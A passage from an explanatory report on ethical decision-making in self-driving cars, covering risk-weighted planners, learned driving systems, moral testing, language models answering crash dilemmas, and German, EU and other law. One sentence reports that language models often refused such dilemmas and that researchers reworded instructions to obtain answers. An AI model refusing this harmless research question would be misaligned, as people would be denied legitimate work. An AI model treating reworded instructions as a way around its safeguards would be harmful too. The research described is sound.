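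Geisslinger analysed the answers of 247 people, after excluding those who had answered a question in under two seconds. About 80 percent of the participants were men, and most were German. The average weights were 0.53 for total risk, 0.35 for maximin and 0.12 for equality. Individual weights varied widely, and Geisslinger acknowledges that the average is a compromise and not a consensus. For 80.6 percent of participants, some combination of the three principles could reproduce all nine answers, compared with about 7 percent if people had answered at random. This is good evidence that the principles can describe such choices. But the questions offered only probabilities and harms, so participants could not show that they cared about something else, such as who had caused the danger.

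The table shows the total harm from simulated collisions for the planner with these weights, planners that follow a single principle, and the two comparison planners. Harm is the estimated probability of a serious injury, so a total of 15 means roughly 15 expected serious injuries in the 2,000 scenarios.

| Planner | Car | All others | Pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users | Total |
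|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Combined, survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Standard, ignores risk | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

Most of the improvement comes from considering risk at all. Because a car that avoids collisions to reduce its own risk also avoids hitting other people, even the selfish planner caused only about half as much harm as the standard one, and less than half as much to vulnerable road users.

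Replacing the selfish planner with the combined one reduced harm to vulnerable road users by 1.91, but it raised the car's own harm by 0.51 and harm to people in other vehicles (the difference between the second and third columns) by 1.07. The combined planner therefore protected vulnerable road users partly by shifting harm to people in other vehicles, and total harm fell by only 0.33.

The combined planner did hardly any better than the one that minimised total risk alone. It caused slightly less harm to vulnerable road users but slightly more overall, and these differences could easily be chance because the simulations produced few collisions. Equality protected vulnerable road users best, but led to much more harm to the car. Maximin caused almost as much harm as ignoring risk. This may be because this version avoids the worst conceivable collision even when a milder one is far more likely.

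Adding a maximum acceptable risk to the combined planner reduced total harm from 15.21 to 12.00 when the limit was one in 100,000. A limit ten times stricter reduced it only to 12.73. In the simulation, other traffic never brakes, so a car that stopped could be hit. On a real road, a stricter limit would probably make the car slow down or stop, and other drivers would adjust.

These figures can't be used to estimate injuries on real roads. The designed scenarios are so hard that the winning planners in the two phases of a 2023 competition on CommonRoad solved only 36 and 50 percent of them. The simulation is better for comparing planners, although fixed traffic may also favour some planners over others.

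The ethical formula takes almost no computing time, but estimating the risks takes much more. On one core of a laptop processor, the thesis's prototype needed 1.1 milliseconds per trajectory for ordinary planning, plus 1.3 for risk and 0.3 for responsibility. That adds up to 270 milliseconds for 100 trajectories, not counting the time needed to predict other people's movements, while the planner is supposed to produce a new plan every 100 milliseconds. Faster code and parallel processing could close this gap. The Technical University of Munich announced plans in a press release to test the software in traffic on its research vehicle EDGAR (TUM, 2023). The thesis still describes this as future work.

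### Do the principles belong together?

Lando Kirchmair and Norbert Paulo criticised the planner in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kirchmair and Paulo argued that Geisslinger and colleagues had taken some ethical principles out of context, and that the principles can directly oppose each other in some scenarios.

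The maximin term shows how a principle can change when it is written into software. Rawls used maximin to choose the basic rules of a society, where the worst-off people actually are badly off. The planner applies it to an injury that will probably never happen. Used alone, the term would make the planner choose a certain harm of 0.6 over a one-in-a-million chance of a harm of 0.7, which people behind a veil of ignorance would be very unlikely to accept.

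Geisslinger's thesis, submitted later in 2023, offers a defence relevant to both objections. It argues that any single principle gives unacceptable results in some cases, and notes that an expert group advising the European Commission had recommended combining several. It also presents the planner as a first suggestion that improves on existing software, and does not claim that it is a complete moral theory.

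This is a good reason to use more than one principle. A weighted formula is meant to settle conflicts between principles, so such conflicts aren't necessarily a fault either. In the simulations, the total-risk and equality terms tended to rise and fall together, while the maximin term was almost unrelated to either. In some scenarios, the best trajectories under any two of the three principles were more than 15 metres apart after two seconds, so the weights sometimes make a large difference. But this defence doesn't justify giving equality a weight of 0.12 rather than 0.3. The only support for 0.12 is a small, unrepresentative survey, and a lower weight won't satisfy a critic who thinks a principle doesn't belong in the formula.

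Geisslinger's reason for leaving out lotteries is weaker. Geisslinger argues in the thesis that a random choice could make the car follow a trajectory other than the apparently best one. But people who favour lotteries deny that the trajectory with the lowest cost is always the best, because it may place the risk on the same kind of person every time. Geisslinger replies that the equality principle already covers this concern, but that principle only compares risks within one situation, so it can't balance who bears them over many situations.

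### Whose view of the risk?

Tolksdorf and colleagues also object that planners usually calculate risk from the car's point of view, although a manoeuvre the car calculates to be safe can look dangerous to someone else. For example, a self-driving car may overtake a slower one through its blind spot and cut in ahead. It has tracked the slower car throughout and calculated that there is enough room, but the other driver, who hasn't seen it coming, may be alarmed.

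Critics say that the Munich planner ignores differences in what each side knows and in how badly each would be hurt. The criticism about knowledge is fair, but the one about injury is not, because the planner's harm formula gives a cyclist and a car very different values for the same collision.

Their own planner calculates two risks for each pair of road users. One is the risk to the self-driving car, given its uncertainty about the other road user's movements. The other is the risk to that road user, given their uncertainty about what the self-driving car will do. An "egoistic" version of the planner minimises only the first risk, an "altruistic" version only the second, and a "collective" version the average of the two. All three are also designed to keep the car close to a planned route and speed.

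Tolksdorf and colleagues tested the versions in 683 CommonRoad scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 with merging lanes and 65 from recordings of an American highway. Software can't yet estimate well how uncertain other people are about a car's movements, so they set this uncertainty by hand to low, moderate or high. They ran every scenario once with the egoistic version, which ignores this setting, and three times with each of the others.

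In one T-junction scenario, the egoistic car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the collective and altruistic cars waited for it to pass. Across all the scenarios, the collective version raised the self-driving car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 percent compared with the egoistic version, and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 percent. These percentages have different baselines, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the net change in risk. However, the combined risk was equal or lower with the collective version at every level of uncertainty.

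The altruistic version did worst because it put the self-driving car at much greater risk without consistently making other people much safer than the collective version did. Considering others also slowed the collective car very little. At the T-junctions, it travelled about 52 metres on average, within roughly 1 percent of the egoistic car's distance.

The results share some limits with the Munich simulations, since the other road users again followed fixed paths. The researchers also measured success by the same kind of risk the planner was minimising, and did not count injuries. If the formula misjudges how uncertain a driver is, the car could reduce the calculated risk without making that driver safer.

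It is also unclear whether the second risk measures danger or alarm. A driver who can't predict what a self-driving car will do may be in more danger, because they might brake or swerve at the wrong moment. But nobody in these simulations brakes or swerves in response, so the results don't include that danger. If the driver is only frightened, a planner may still have good reason to consider it, as with the car that brakes late for a pedestrian. Designers would then have to decide how much fear should count relative to injury, and combining the two in one number hides that decision.

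The collective version also gives attentive drivers less room than inattentive ones. In a merging scenario, the car took a narrow gap when the other drivers' uncertainty was low, and waited for a larger gap when it was moderate or high. Tolksdorf and colleagues welcome this as socially acceptable driving, and it does protect people who haven't noticed the car. But it puts drivers at a disadvantage for watching the car closely, much as a harm-minimising car would hit a motorcyclist who wears a helmet rather than one who doesn't.

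## What if the car learns to drive from data?

The Munich planner stores the weight it gives to equality as a number, and an engineer who thinks 0.12 is too low can raise it. A car that has learned to drive may have no such number. Its software is a neural network, which uses many adjustable values called parameters to turn sensor data into a movement. In the simplest kind of training, engineers feed recorded driving into the network, compare its output with what the driver did, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the difference. After many repetitions, the network may leave cyclists plenty of room, but no single parameter or line of code sets that priority.

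Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, considers this an advantage. In a talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026), he describes a puddle in the car's lane, where a rule against entering the oncoming lane conflicts with a rule against driving through puddles. Which rule should take priority depends on whether another vehicle is coming and whether the car could see one. Elluswamy calls this a "tiny trolley problem" and thinks separate rules can't solve it. According to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, he believes that training on human data teaches the car "values that are aligned with what humans value".

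But recordings include drivers' bad habits, and copying them can even make a habit more common. Suppose 70 of 100 drivers squeeze past a cyclist on a narrow road and 30 wait. A network that always picks the most likely movement will squeeze past every time. Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, tries to reduce the problem by training its system mainly on expert drivers.

Recordings also contain few emergencies. Elluswamy estimates that Tesla's fleet can produce 500 years of driving data a day, most of it boring. At an average of 30 mph, that is about 130 million miles a day. If one fatal crash in 100 involves a choice about whom to hit, as assumed earlier for American roads, the fleet would record such a choice about once every 70 days. The driver's split-second reaction might also be a poor example to learn from.

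Engineers still make moral decisions about a learned system when they choose its training data, rewards and tests. In one of Elluswamy's examples, a Tesla drove rather close to a pedestrian and the human driver took over. Tesla recreated the scene in a simulator and checked that a newer network kept further away. Someone had to decide that the old distance was too small, even though this didn't require writing a rule about passing distance.

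### What is learned and what is still checked

Waymo, Tesla and the British company Wayve all train their systems "end to end", according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. This means that corrections to the car's final movement also adjust the parts of the network that process sensor data. A system trained this way may still have separate parts.

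Tesla uses a single neural network that turns camera video, sound, navigation instructions and the car's own motion into steering and acceleration. Wayve also feeds raw sensor data into a neural network (Fortune, 2025). Understanding AI noted a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's diagram but could find no details of how it works.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system with three main parts. The first combines camera, lidar and radar data to locate objects quickly. The second, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, is a vision-language model (an AI system that handles images and text). It helps with unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is physically clear. The third part uses the output of the other two to predict what other road users will do and to generate trajectories. Waymo trains large "teacher" models, then uses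 them to train smaller "student" models that can run in a car.

A separate layer then checks every trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and intervenes if one breaks a limit or risks a collision, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). The company calls this layer "AI-based", so it is more than a list of handwritten rules. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models still hallucinate, and that relying on a single end-to-end system introduces risks.

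Other companies combine learning with rules in similar ways. According to NVIDIA, which supplies the technology, the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs an end-to-end driving system and a conventional safety system in parallel. Aurora requires its trucks to obey certain fixed rules, such as not leaving the roadway. Its engineers can write that rule only because the software has an explicit representation of the roadway. Aurora acknowledges that the traffic code doesn't specify how quickly a driver should slow down after another vehicle cuts in.

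Such checks leave many moral choices to the learned part. If one trajectory passes a cyclist at 1.5 metres and another at 2 metres, both may be legal and physically safe enough to be approved. The network determines how much room the cyclist gets, and none of these companies' descriptions explains how it weighs that room against delay. A check on traffic law also doesn't guarantee that a car will obey it. Waymo's cars drove into construction closures in 2026, after the company had described its validation layer.

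### Training a car to limit risk to others

One response is to change what the network learns to achieve. In reinforcement learning, software tries out movements in a simulator, receives rewards or penalties, and gradually learns which movements lead to the highest total. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, added a limit on risk to this method. Their system, EthicAR, looks for a policy π (a way of choosing movements) that solves

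maximise J(π), subject to D(π) ≤ η

To enforce the limit, the software trains the policy to maximise J − λ(D − η), where J is the expected total reward, D is the expected total risk, η is the limit on that risk and λ sets the penalty for exceeding it. The software raises λ as long as the risk is above the limit. For example, if the limit is 0.6 and the policy's risk is 0.8, the penalty is 2 when λ is 10 and 10 when λ is 50.

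The reward gives 25 points for reaching the destination. It subtracts 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian, hitting a cyclist or leaving the road, so the reward alone penalizes hitting a pedestrian no more than driving off the road. Smaller terms encourage progress, a steady speed and smooth driving.

The risk cost comes from the Munich planner and combines total risk, equality and maximin, but leaves out responsibility. A "selfish" version counts only the risk to the car, and a "standard" version has no risk cost.

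Because danger is rare in normal traffic, the cost is usually close to zero and the network has little to learn from. Li and Okhrin therefore made the software replay more often the moments where it had most misjudged the reward or the cost. They trained each version for 1.5 million steps of a tenth of a second, or about 42 hours of simulated driving, on 1,300 scenes recorded by Waymo's cars, then tested it on 75 other scenes. The table shows average risk with the strictest limit, 0.6. The limit does not apply to the last two versions.

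| Version | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | 0.029 | 0.071 |
| Selfish | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Ethical, without the extra replays | 0.049 | 0.165 |
| Selfish, without the extra replays | 0.044 | 0.154 |
| Ethical, with the risk cost in the reward and no limit | 0.045 | 0.158 |
| Standard | 0.082 | 0.398 |

As with the Munich planner, most of the improvement comes from considering risk at all. Even the selfish version reduced the risk to others by three-quarters compared with the standard one. The table also shows that a good objective is not enough if the car doesn't learn it well. Without the extra replays, the ethical version put others at slightly more risk than the selfish one did.

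The ethical version's lead over the selfish one is harder to interpret. Li and Okhrin conclude that considering others also protects the car. But they applied the same limit to two different quantities, one with three terms and the other with one, so the limit may have been stricter for the ethical version. With the loosest limit, 1.0, the selfish version exposed the car to less risk than the ethical one did (0.025 against 0.031).

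In one scene, the car followed a cyclist on a two-way road with heavy traffic in the other lane. The standard version tried to overtake and came uncomfortably close to the cyclist, while the ethical version stayed behind. The risk cost gives cyclists no explicit priority, but the reward penalises hitting a cyclist more than hitting a vehicle.

The limit applies to the average over many drives, so a policy can meet it and still take a large risk on a particular drive. The Munich planner instead applies its maximum acceptable risk to each trajectory. The simulation also gave the network accurate information about everyone nearby, which a real car's sensors can't always do.

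### Replanning when a trajectory suits people badly

A second response leaves the driving system as it is and adds a supervisor. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) scores from 0 to 1 how well a car's behaviour fits the reasons of three parties: a policymaker who wants the car to stay in its lane, a cyclist who wants to feel safe and comfortable, and the car's driver, who wants to arrive quickly. If any score falls below 0.7, the car must look for a new trajectory.

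The driver's score, for example, stays at 1 for the first ten seconds that the car spends within 12 metres of the cyclist. After that it is

R = e^(−0.2 · (t − 10))

where t is the time in seconds. The score is 0.82 after 11 seconds and 0.67 after 12.

Suryana and colleagues tested the supervisor in one simulated scene, where a car catches up with a slow cyclist on a narrow two-way road. Without the supervisor, the car followed the cyclist all the way, repeatedly slowing down and speeding up, and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. With the supervisor, the driver's low score triggered replanning after 11.5 seconds. The planner then lowered the penalty for entering the other lane, and the car overtook the cyclist and arrived after 18 seconds. The scores also explain why the car changed its plan.

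The supervisor can detect a conflict between reasons but can't resolve it. Overtaking raised the driver's score but temporarily lowered the policymaker's and the cyclist's, and Suryana and colleagues leave the choice between such reasons to future work. The test used a conventional planner, but the supervisor needs only the car's movements and the positions of the lane and the cyclist. It could therefore also monitor a learned system that provides this information.

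A companion paper, *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025), scores four trajectories for a similar scene with no oncoming traffic. When all three parties had equal weight, overtaking with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind the cyclist scored lowest, but other weights changed the ranking.

The formulas may explain why the smallest gap won. Suppose the car widens its gap to the cyclist from 1 to 2 metres, which puts it 1.5 metres over the centre line instead of 0.5. If the cyclist wants 8 metres, the threshold in the first paper, the safety part of the cyclist's score rises only from 0.25 to 0.30, while the policymaker's score falls from 0.90 to 0.74. The extra metre therefore lowers the total, even though it could matter a great deal to the cyclist. The scores are easy to read, but they can misrepresent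 the cyclist's reasons if the formula captures those reasons poorly.

Li and Okhrin count staying behind the cyclist as a success, while Suryana and colleagues count it as a failure. Part of the difference is that oncoming traffic made overtaking dangerous in Li and Okhrin's scene. But Suryana and colleagues also scored the driver's impatience separately, and that score can trigger replanning even when nobody is in danger.

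### Changing one detail at a time

The third response tests a finished car without looking inside its software, which makes it suitable for learned systems. Testers usually compare a program's output with the correct answer, but people disagree about the correct answer to a crash dilemma. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, use metamorphic testing instead, which checks whether the outputs for related inputs have the right relationship to each other. They propose four requirements:

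- The car should behave identically if only a personal feature, such as a pedestrian's age or gender, changes.
- It should be less likely to hit a person than an animal.
- If one lane has fewer people than the other, the number of casualties should be no higher than the number in that lane.
- It should be more likely to hit pedestrians who are breaking traffic rules than pedestrians who are obeying them.

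Two invented scenes show how the third requirement works. In both, the car is going too fast to stop but can steer into the left lane. In the first scene, one adult is in the car's lane and two are in the left lane, so the car may hit at most one person. The tester then changes only the number of adults in the car's lane, from one to three. Now the car may hit at most two people, so it should change lanes.

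| How the car behaves | Hits in first scene | Hits in second scene | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stays in its lane | 1 | 3 | Fails the second |
| Always swerves left | 2 | 2 | Fails the first |
| Steers towards the smaller group | 1 | 2 | Passes both |

The first scene alone would not distinguish a car that steers towards the smaller group from one that never changes lanes. A car could still pass both scenes by luck, so testers would need to repeat them with other positions and speeds.

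Tang and colleagues tried their method on the driving software built into a commercial simulator, VIRES VTD. They started the car too fast to avoid a collision, for example at 100 km/h. In one scene, a woman stood in front of the car and a girl in the left lane, and the car tended to hit the girl. In another, the car hit a pedestrian instead of a boar.

These results show what the car did but not why. The car may have swerved left because of the road layout, without distinguishing the girl from the woman. It would help to repeat the test with the two swapped. If the car still swerved left and hit the woman, age would not explain its behaviour. A failure could also come from perception. Tang and colleagues cite research in which detection software missed children about 20 percent more often than adults. A test of the whole car could reveal this problem even if its planner ignored age.

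The formulas for the second and fourth requirements need a correction. Each is met only if one probability is strictly greater than the other, so a car that stopped in time for both the pedestrian and the boar would fail, because both probabilities would be zero. Testers should either allow ties or use these requirements only when a collision is unavoidable.

### Asking language models about crashes

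Researchers have also put the Moral Machine's dilemmas to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 versions of models, including Llama, Gemma, Qwen, DeepSeek, GPT and Claude, nearly all released in 2024 and 2025. Most answered 10,000 dilemmas, though those that reasoned at length before answering had only 5,000. Takemoto calculated the same nine effects for each model as the original experiment had for people, then measured the distance between the two sets:

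D = √(Σ (mₖ − hₖ)²)

Here mₖ is the model's effect for attribute k, such as age, and hₖ is the human effect. A distance of zero means that the model's preferences exactly match the human average.

Larger models were generally closer to the human answers. The distance fell by about 21 percent for each tenfold increase in size, so halving it would take a model about 1,000 times larger. Size explained only half the variation between models. Models that reasoned at length were closer to the human answers than others of the same size, especially among small models.

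*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 models could predict groups of people's answers to questions from 20 datasets, including the Moral Machine, rather than asking the models for their own choices. A perfect prediction scores 100, and one no better than guessing that every answer is equally popular scores 0. For example, if 80 percent of people chose the first of two answers and a model predicted 62 percent, it would score 40, because it closed 40 percent of the gap between an even guess and the truth.

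Across all 20 datasets, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored highest with 40.8, followed by GPT-4.1 with 34.6 and DeepSeek-R1 with 34.5. The models did worse on the Moral Machine than on ordinary opinion surveys. Newer models may predict people's answers better.

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* reports that models frequently refused to answer the dilemmas at first because of their built-in safety training. Researchers can change the instructions to get an answer, but it may be one that the model would not normally give.

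Even a reliable answer to a written dilemma would not show how a car built on the same model would steer. Like the questionnaires, a written dilemma presents facts with a certainty that a car's sensors can't provide. Developers also change a language model when they train it on driving data, and the resulting system produces trajectories instead of words. Waymo's vision-language model only supplies hints about a scene, because it is too slow and too weak at spatial reasoning to control the car. Other parts of the system generate and check the trajectory. If Gemini wrote that a car should save five pedestrians, we would still know almost nothing about whether a Waymo would swerve. To find out, researchers would have to run the car's complete software in a simulator and recreate the dilemma as a traffic situation.

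### Moral behaviour or agreement with surveys?

Takemoto uses "alignment" to mean agreement with the Moral Machine's average answers, which came mostly from people in Western countries, and says this is not a universal moral standard. The measure can penalise fair treatment. The Moral Machine's users preferred to spare executives over homeless people, with an effect of 0.35 for social status. A model that ignored status but matched users on the other eight attributes would be at a distance of 0.35 from their answers, while one that also copied their status preference would be at a distance of zero. Yet most people reject that preference when they can choose equal treatment, so LaCroix's objection to using the Moral Machine as a benchmark applies here too.

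The metamorphic tests depend less on surveys, because Tang and colleagues also used German ethics guidelines and theories of basic human values. Their requirement to ignore age conflicts with the preferences of Moral Machine users, who strongly favoured the young. Their requirement about traffic rules is closer to a survey result, because they support it with a study in which 86 percent of respondents would hit a girl crossing on red rather than an elderly woman crossing on green. A car that treated both pedestrians the same would fail the test, although equal treatment was the most common choice in Bigman and Gray's first study.

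EthicAR and the human-reasons supervisor avoid this dependence on crash surveys, but their designers mostly judged them by the same quantities that the systems were built to control. Li and Okhrin also counted the moments when others were at high risk and a collision was less than two seconds away if everyone kept moving as they were. The ethical version had only three. Developers could make similar checks on a complete car, for example by replacing an adult at the kerb with a child and measuring how early the car slows down. If it slows down later for the child, they should fix that danger, whatever people answer about whom to save in a crash.

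## What do laws and manufacturers decide?

Most laws on self-driving cars set how safe a car must be and leave open whom it should protect. Germany is the main exception. Its rules for crash dilemmas began as an ethics code, and European Union law now includes some of them.

### The German ethics code

In 2016 Germany's transport minister asked 14 people to draft ethical guidelines for automated driving. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional court judge, chaired the group, which included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a Catholic bishop, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published 20 rules the following June.

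Most of the rules concern other matters, such as licensing, data, cyberattacks and how a car hands control back to a driver. Rule 2 permits licensing only if automated cars are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. Under Rule 5, developers should prevent dilemmas from arising, partly by making cars drive defensively, "posing as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users". Three rules cover crashes that the car can no longer avoid.

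Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property. The commission knew this could go wrong, since a car that hits a road tanker to spare a person might cause an oil spill. It chose the simple rule anyway because engineers can program it and it should reduce harm in most cases.

Rule 8 states that nobody can program a choice between one human life and another in a way that is beyond ethical question. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court may still find the driver not culpable. The court judges the particular situation afterwards, and the commission doubted that programmers could turn such judgments into general instructions.

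Rule 9 has four parts:

- It forbids "any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)".
- It forbids offsetting victims against one another.
- It accepts that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".
- People involved in creating the risks of mobility "must not sacrifice non-involved parties".

The ban on offsetting seems to conflict with the permission to reduce injuries. The commission answers that when a programmer writes a general rule, nobody knows who will be hurt. If the rule lowers every road user's risk equally, it is at that point in the interest of everyone, including the people it later harms. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which protects the population but harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance. In an actual emergency, however, the commission does not allow a car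 to sacrifice one person to save several.

This distinction is hard to apply to software, because the general rule determines whether the car swerves or stays in the emergency. The condition of equal benefit is also hard to meet. A rule that halved pedestrians' risk and cut cyclists' risk by a tenth would make both groups safer, but it would fail the condition because they wouldn't benefit equally.

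The commission considered one exception, for cases where several people are already in immediate danger. It seemed reasonable then to choose the movement that kills the fewest people. For example, a car heading for three people might steer so that it hits only one of them. Steering into a fourth person on the pavement would be different, because that person was not in danger. The members could not agree on all of this and recommended further study.

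Another difficulty is that the commission's principles can conflict, as its own example shows. A car on a hillside road detects several children playing ahead and can avoid them only by driving over a cliff. The commission holds that nobody may oblige a car's user to die for others, but also that people who create a risk must not sacrifice those who are uninvolved. If the children count as uninvolved, the car may neither drive over the cliff nor hit them. The report seems to give more weight to protecting the uninvolved, as Kauppinen does, but it never defines "non-involved". A man on the pavement surely qualifies, but a cyclist is harder to classify, because cyclists take part in traffic but endanger others much less than cars do.

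### What the German act settles

In August 2017, the German government adopted a plan to implement the rules, according to *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird. The Autonomous Driving Act followed in July 2021. It covers cars that drive themselves within an approved area and requires each car to have a system for avoiding accidents.

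*How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) translates the requirements for this system. The system must be designed to avoid and reduce harm. When it has to choose between harming different legal interests, such as a person and a parked car, it must consider their importance, "with the protection of human life having the highest priority". When the choice is between human lives, it may not use "further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics".

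Kirchmair's translation of the last requirement refers to "harm" to human life. The original German in the federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), is *Gefährdung*, which means endangerment. The ban on considering personal characteristics therefore also applies when nobody is certain to die.

The act omits the rest of rule 9. Kirchmair points out that the act neither forbids offsetting victims against one another nor requires a car to save as many people as possible. A car could comply with its wording whether it hits one person to save five or stays on course and hits the five. The government explained in its bill that it preferred a general framework because a list of individual dilemmas would always be incomplete.

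A manufacturer still can't assume it may choose freely. The German constitution declares human dignity inviolable, and most German legal scholars think this forbids trading one life for several. In 2006 the constitutional court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked plane, because doing so would use innocent people as mere instruments to save others. It is uncertain whether the same reasoning applies to self-driving cars, because the people on such a plane are identifiable, whereas a programmer doesn't know whom a car will endanger.

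Kirchmair thinks that the state should settle the question instead of leaving it to companies, and that the European Convention on Human Rights does not forbid a program that saves the greater number. Kirchmair also warns against taking the answer from criminal law. In 1951 the German lawyer Hans Welzel imagined a railway official who diverts a runaway freight car from a crowded passenger train and kills three workers, and asked whether a court should punish the official. A legislature has to decide what everyone's software should do in future, and the law should not necessarily require an act that a court would excuse.

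An ordinance from 2022 adds that a car must not treat protecting people outside as less important than protecting its occupants, though it does not have to put people outside first. Kirchmair calls this the "Mercedes rule" because it was a response to a Mercedes representative who had said that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first. Daimler, then the parent company, later said that neither programmers nor automated systems may weigh the value of human lives.

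Such a rule is hard to enforce by watching a single movement. In the earlier example of the pedestrian and the cyclist, braking straight is the safest movement for the occupant and the most dangerous for the pedestrian. A designer who chose braking to protect the occupant would violate the ordinance, but one who chose it to avoid endangering the cyclist might not. To tell these apart, an inspector would have to examine the design or test the car in other situations. The government's bill lets the licensing authority rely temporarily on a manufacturer's declaration where it can't yet check a technical requirement.

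The bill also lists data that operators must store after accidents, near-accidents and unplanned swerves, including the car's position, speed, acceleration and software version. The list does not mention the trajectories that the planner rejected, so an investigator could learn that a car swerved but not which alternatives the planner had evaluated.

German law is clearer about breaking traffic rules. The bill discusses an obstacle blocking a lane beside a solid line, like the delivery van in the earlier example. If the car can continue only by breaking the law, it must first put itself in a "minimal-risk" state. It then proposes a way around the obstacle to a human supervisor, who may be elsewhere, and carries out the manoeuvre once the supervisor approves. The car must not carry out a manoeuvre that would endanger someone, even if the supervisor orders it. Under this procedure, a person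 with time to think decides on exceptions, but the traffic behind the car has to wait.

In the bill, the purpose of the minimal-risk state was the greatest possible safety for other road users and third parties. The definition changed before the bill became law, and the current version also includes the car's occupants. It is reproduced in *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a report by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages).

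### From dilemmas to shares of risk

An expert group advising the European Commission, chaired by Jean-François Bonnefon of the Moral Machine team, treated dilemmas differently in 2020. Its 20 recommendations cover road safety, privacy, fairness, explainability and responsibility. Under recommendation 5, cars should adapt their behaviour around vulnerable road users. Recommendation 6 concerns how cars continually distribute risk in pursuit of safety and equality, as Krügel and Uhl describe.

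On this approach, a dilemma is an extreme case of the decisions about risk that a car makes all the time. If a car is passing between a cyclist and a van, and the van suddenly moves over, making a collision unavoidable, the car applies the same principles as before to much higher probabilities, so it needs no separate rule about whom to sacrifice. The group thought that regulating exactly what a car does in such a crash might be impossible, but that the car's behaviour could be ethical if it followed from a fair distribution of risk.

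Regulators could check this with statistics, for example by comparing cyclists' share of injuries with their share of traffic. Someone must still decide how much total safety to give up for a more equal distribution, which is the same trade-off that the weights in the Munich planner set. The group's recommendations, which are not binding, also include revising some traffic rules and investigating when self-driving cars might break them.

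The EU followed with binding rules in 2022, in its regulation on approving fully automated vehicles. The rules repeat two German principles. A car that must choose between human lives may not weight them by personal characteristics, and it may not put people inside the car above people outside. Neither principle determines whether the car should save the larger group. Under the rules, manufacturers should also consider road users' vulnerability when designing how the car avoids collisions. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages reported that, as of May 2026, manufacturers could obtain EU approval for such vehicles only in small series of up to 1,500 a year.

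### Britain, the United Nations, the United States and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a safety standard and does not rank possible victims. It requires the government to issue a statement of safety principles, which must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for safer British roads overall. A car qualifies as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally, and the act defines "legally" as with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence.

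Self-driving cars could make roads safer overall while making them more dangerous for some people. Suppose that, over the same distance, human drivers would kill 100 vehicle occupants and 40 pedestrians, while self-driving cars would kill 30 occupants and 50 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall from 140 to 80, but pedestrian deaths would rise by a quarter. To prevent this, the principles would need to set a standard for each group of road users as well as for the total.

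The United Nations rules also focus on safety. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, forbids the system from causing any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The car must avoid a collision if it can do so safely and without causing another, for example by swerving into an empty lane. If it cannot avoid one person without hitting another, the regulation sets no order of priority. Drafts of a broader UN regulation on automated driving set none either. They require a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the system is free of unreasonable risk.

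In the United States, federal vehicle safety standards mainly cover equipment such as brakes and airbags. Manufacturers certify for themselves that a car meets these standards, and NHTSA can demand a recall if it later finds a safety defect. No federal standard specifies whom a self-driving car should protect. States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads. California's 2018 rules for driverless services require a manufacturer to certify that its cars obey traffic law, except where breaking it would make the occupants or other road users safer. The rules don't specify what a car should do if breaking the law would make its occupants safer but a cyclist less safe.

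Chinese rules, at least for driverless taxis, mostly concern supervision and compensation. The transport ministry's 2023 guidelines allow one remote safety operator to supervise up to three fully driverless taxis. A 2022 regulation in Shenzhen, where Apollo Go carries passengers, requires the owner or manager of a car without a driver to pay for the harm it is liable for. The owner or manager can recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect caused the harm. Neither provision specifies whom the car should protect in a crash.

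### What companies publish

Most laws leave the choice open, so much depends on the companies. Martinho, Herber and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry*, looked for the companies' views in business and technical reports. They found 86 usable documents from 29 of the 66 companies that held a Californian test permit in June 2020. They read the documents for 21 ethical issues, then checked their findings with software that searched for related words.

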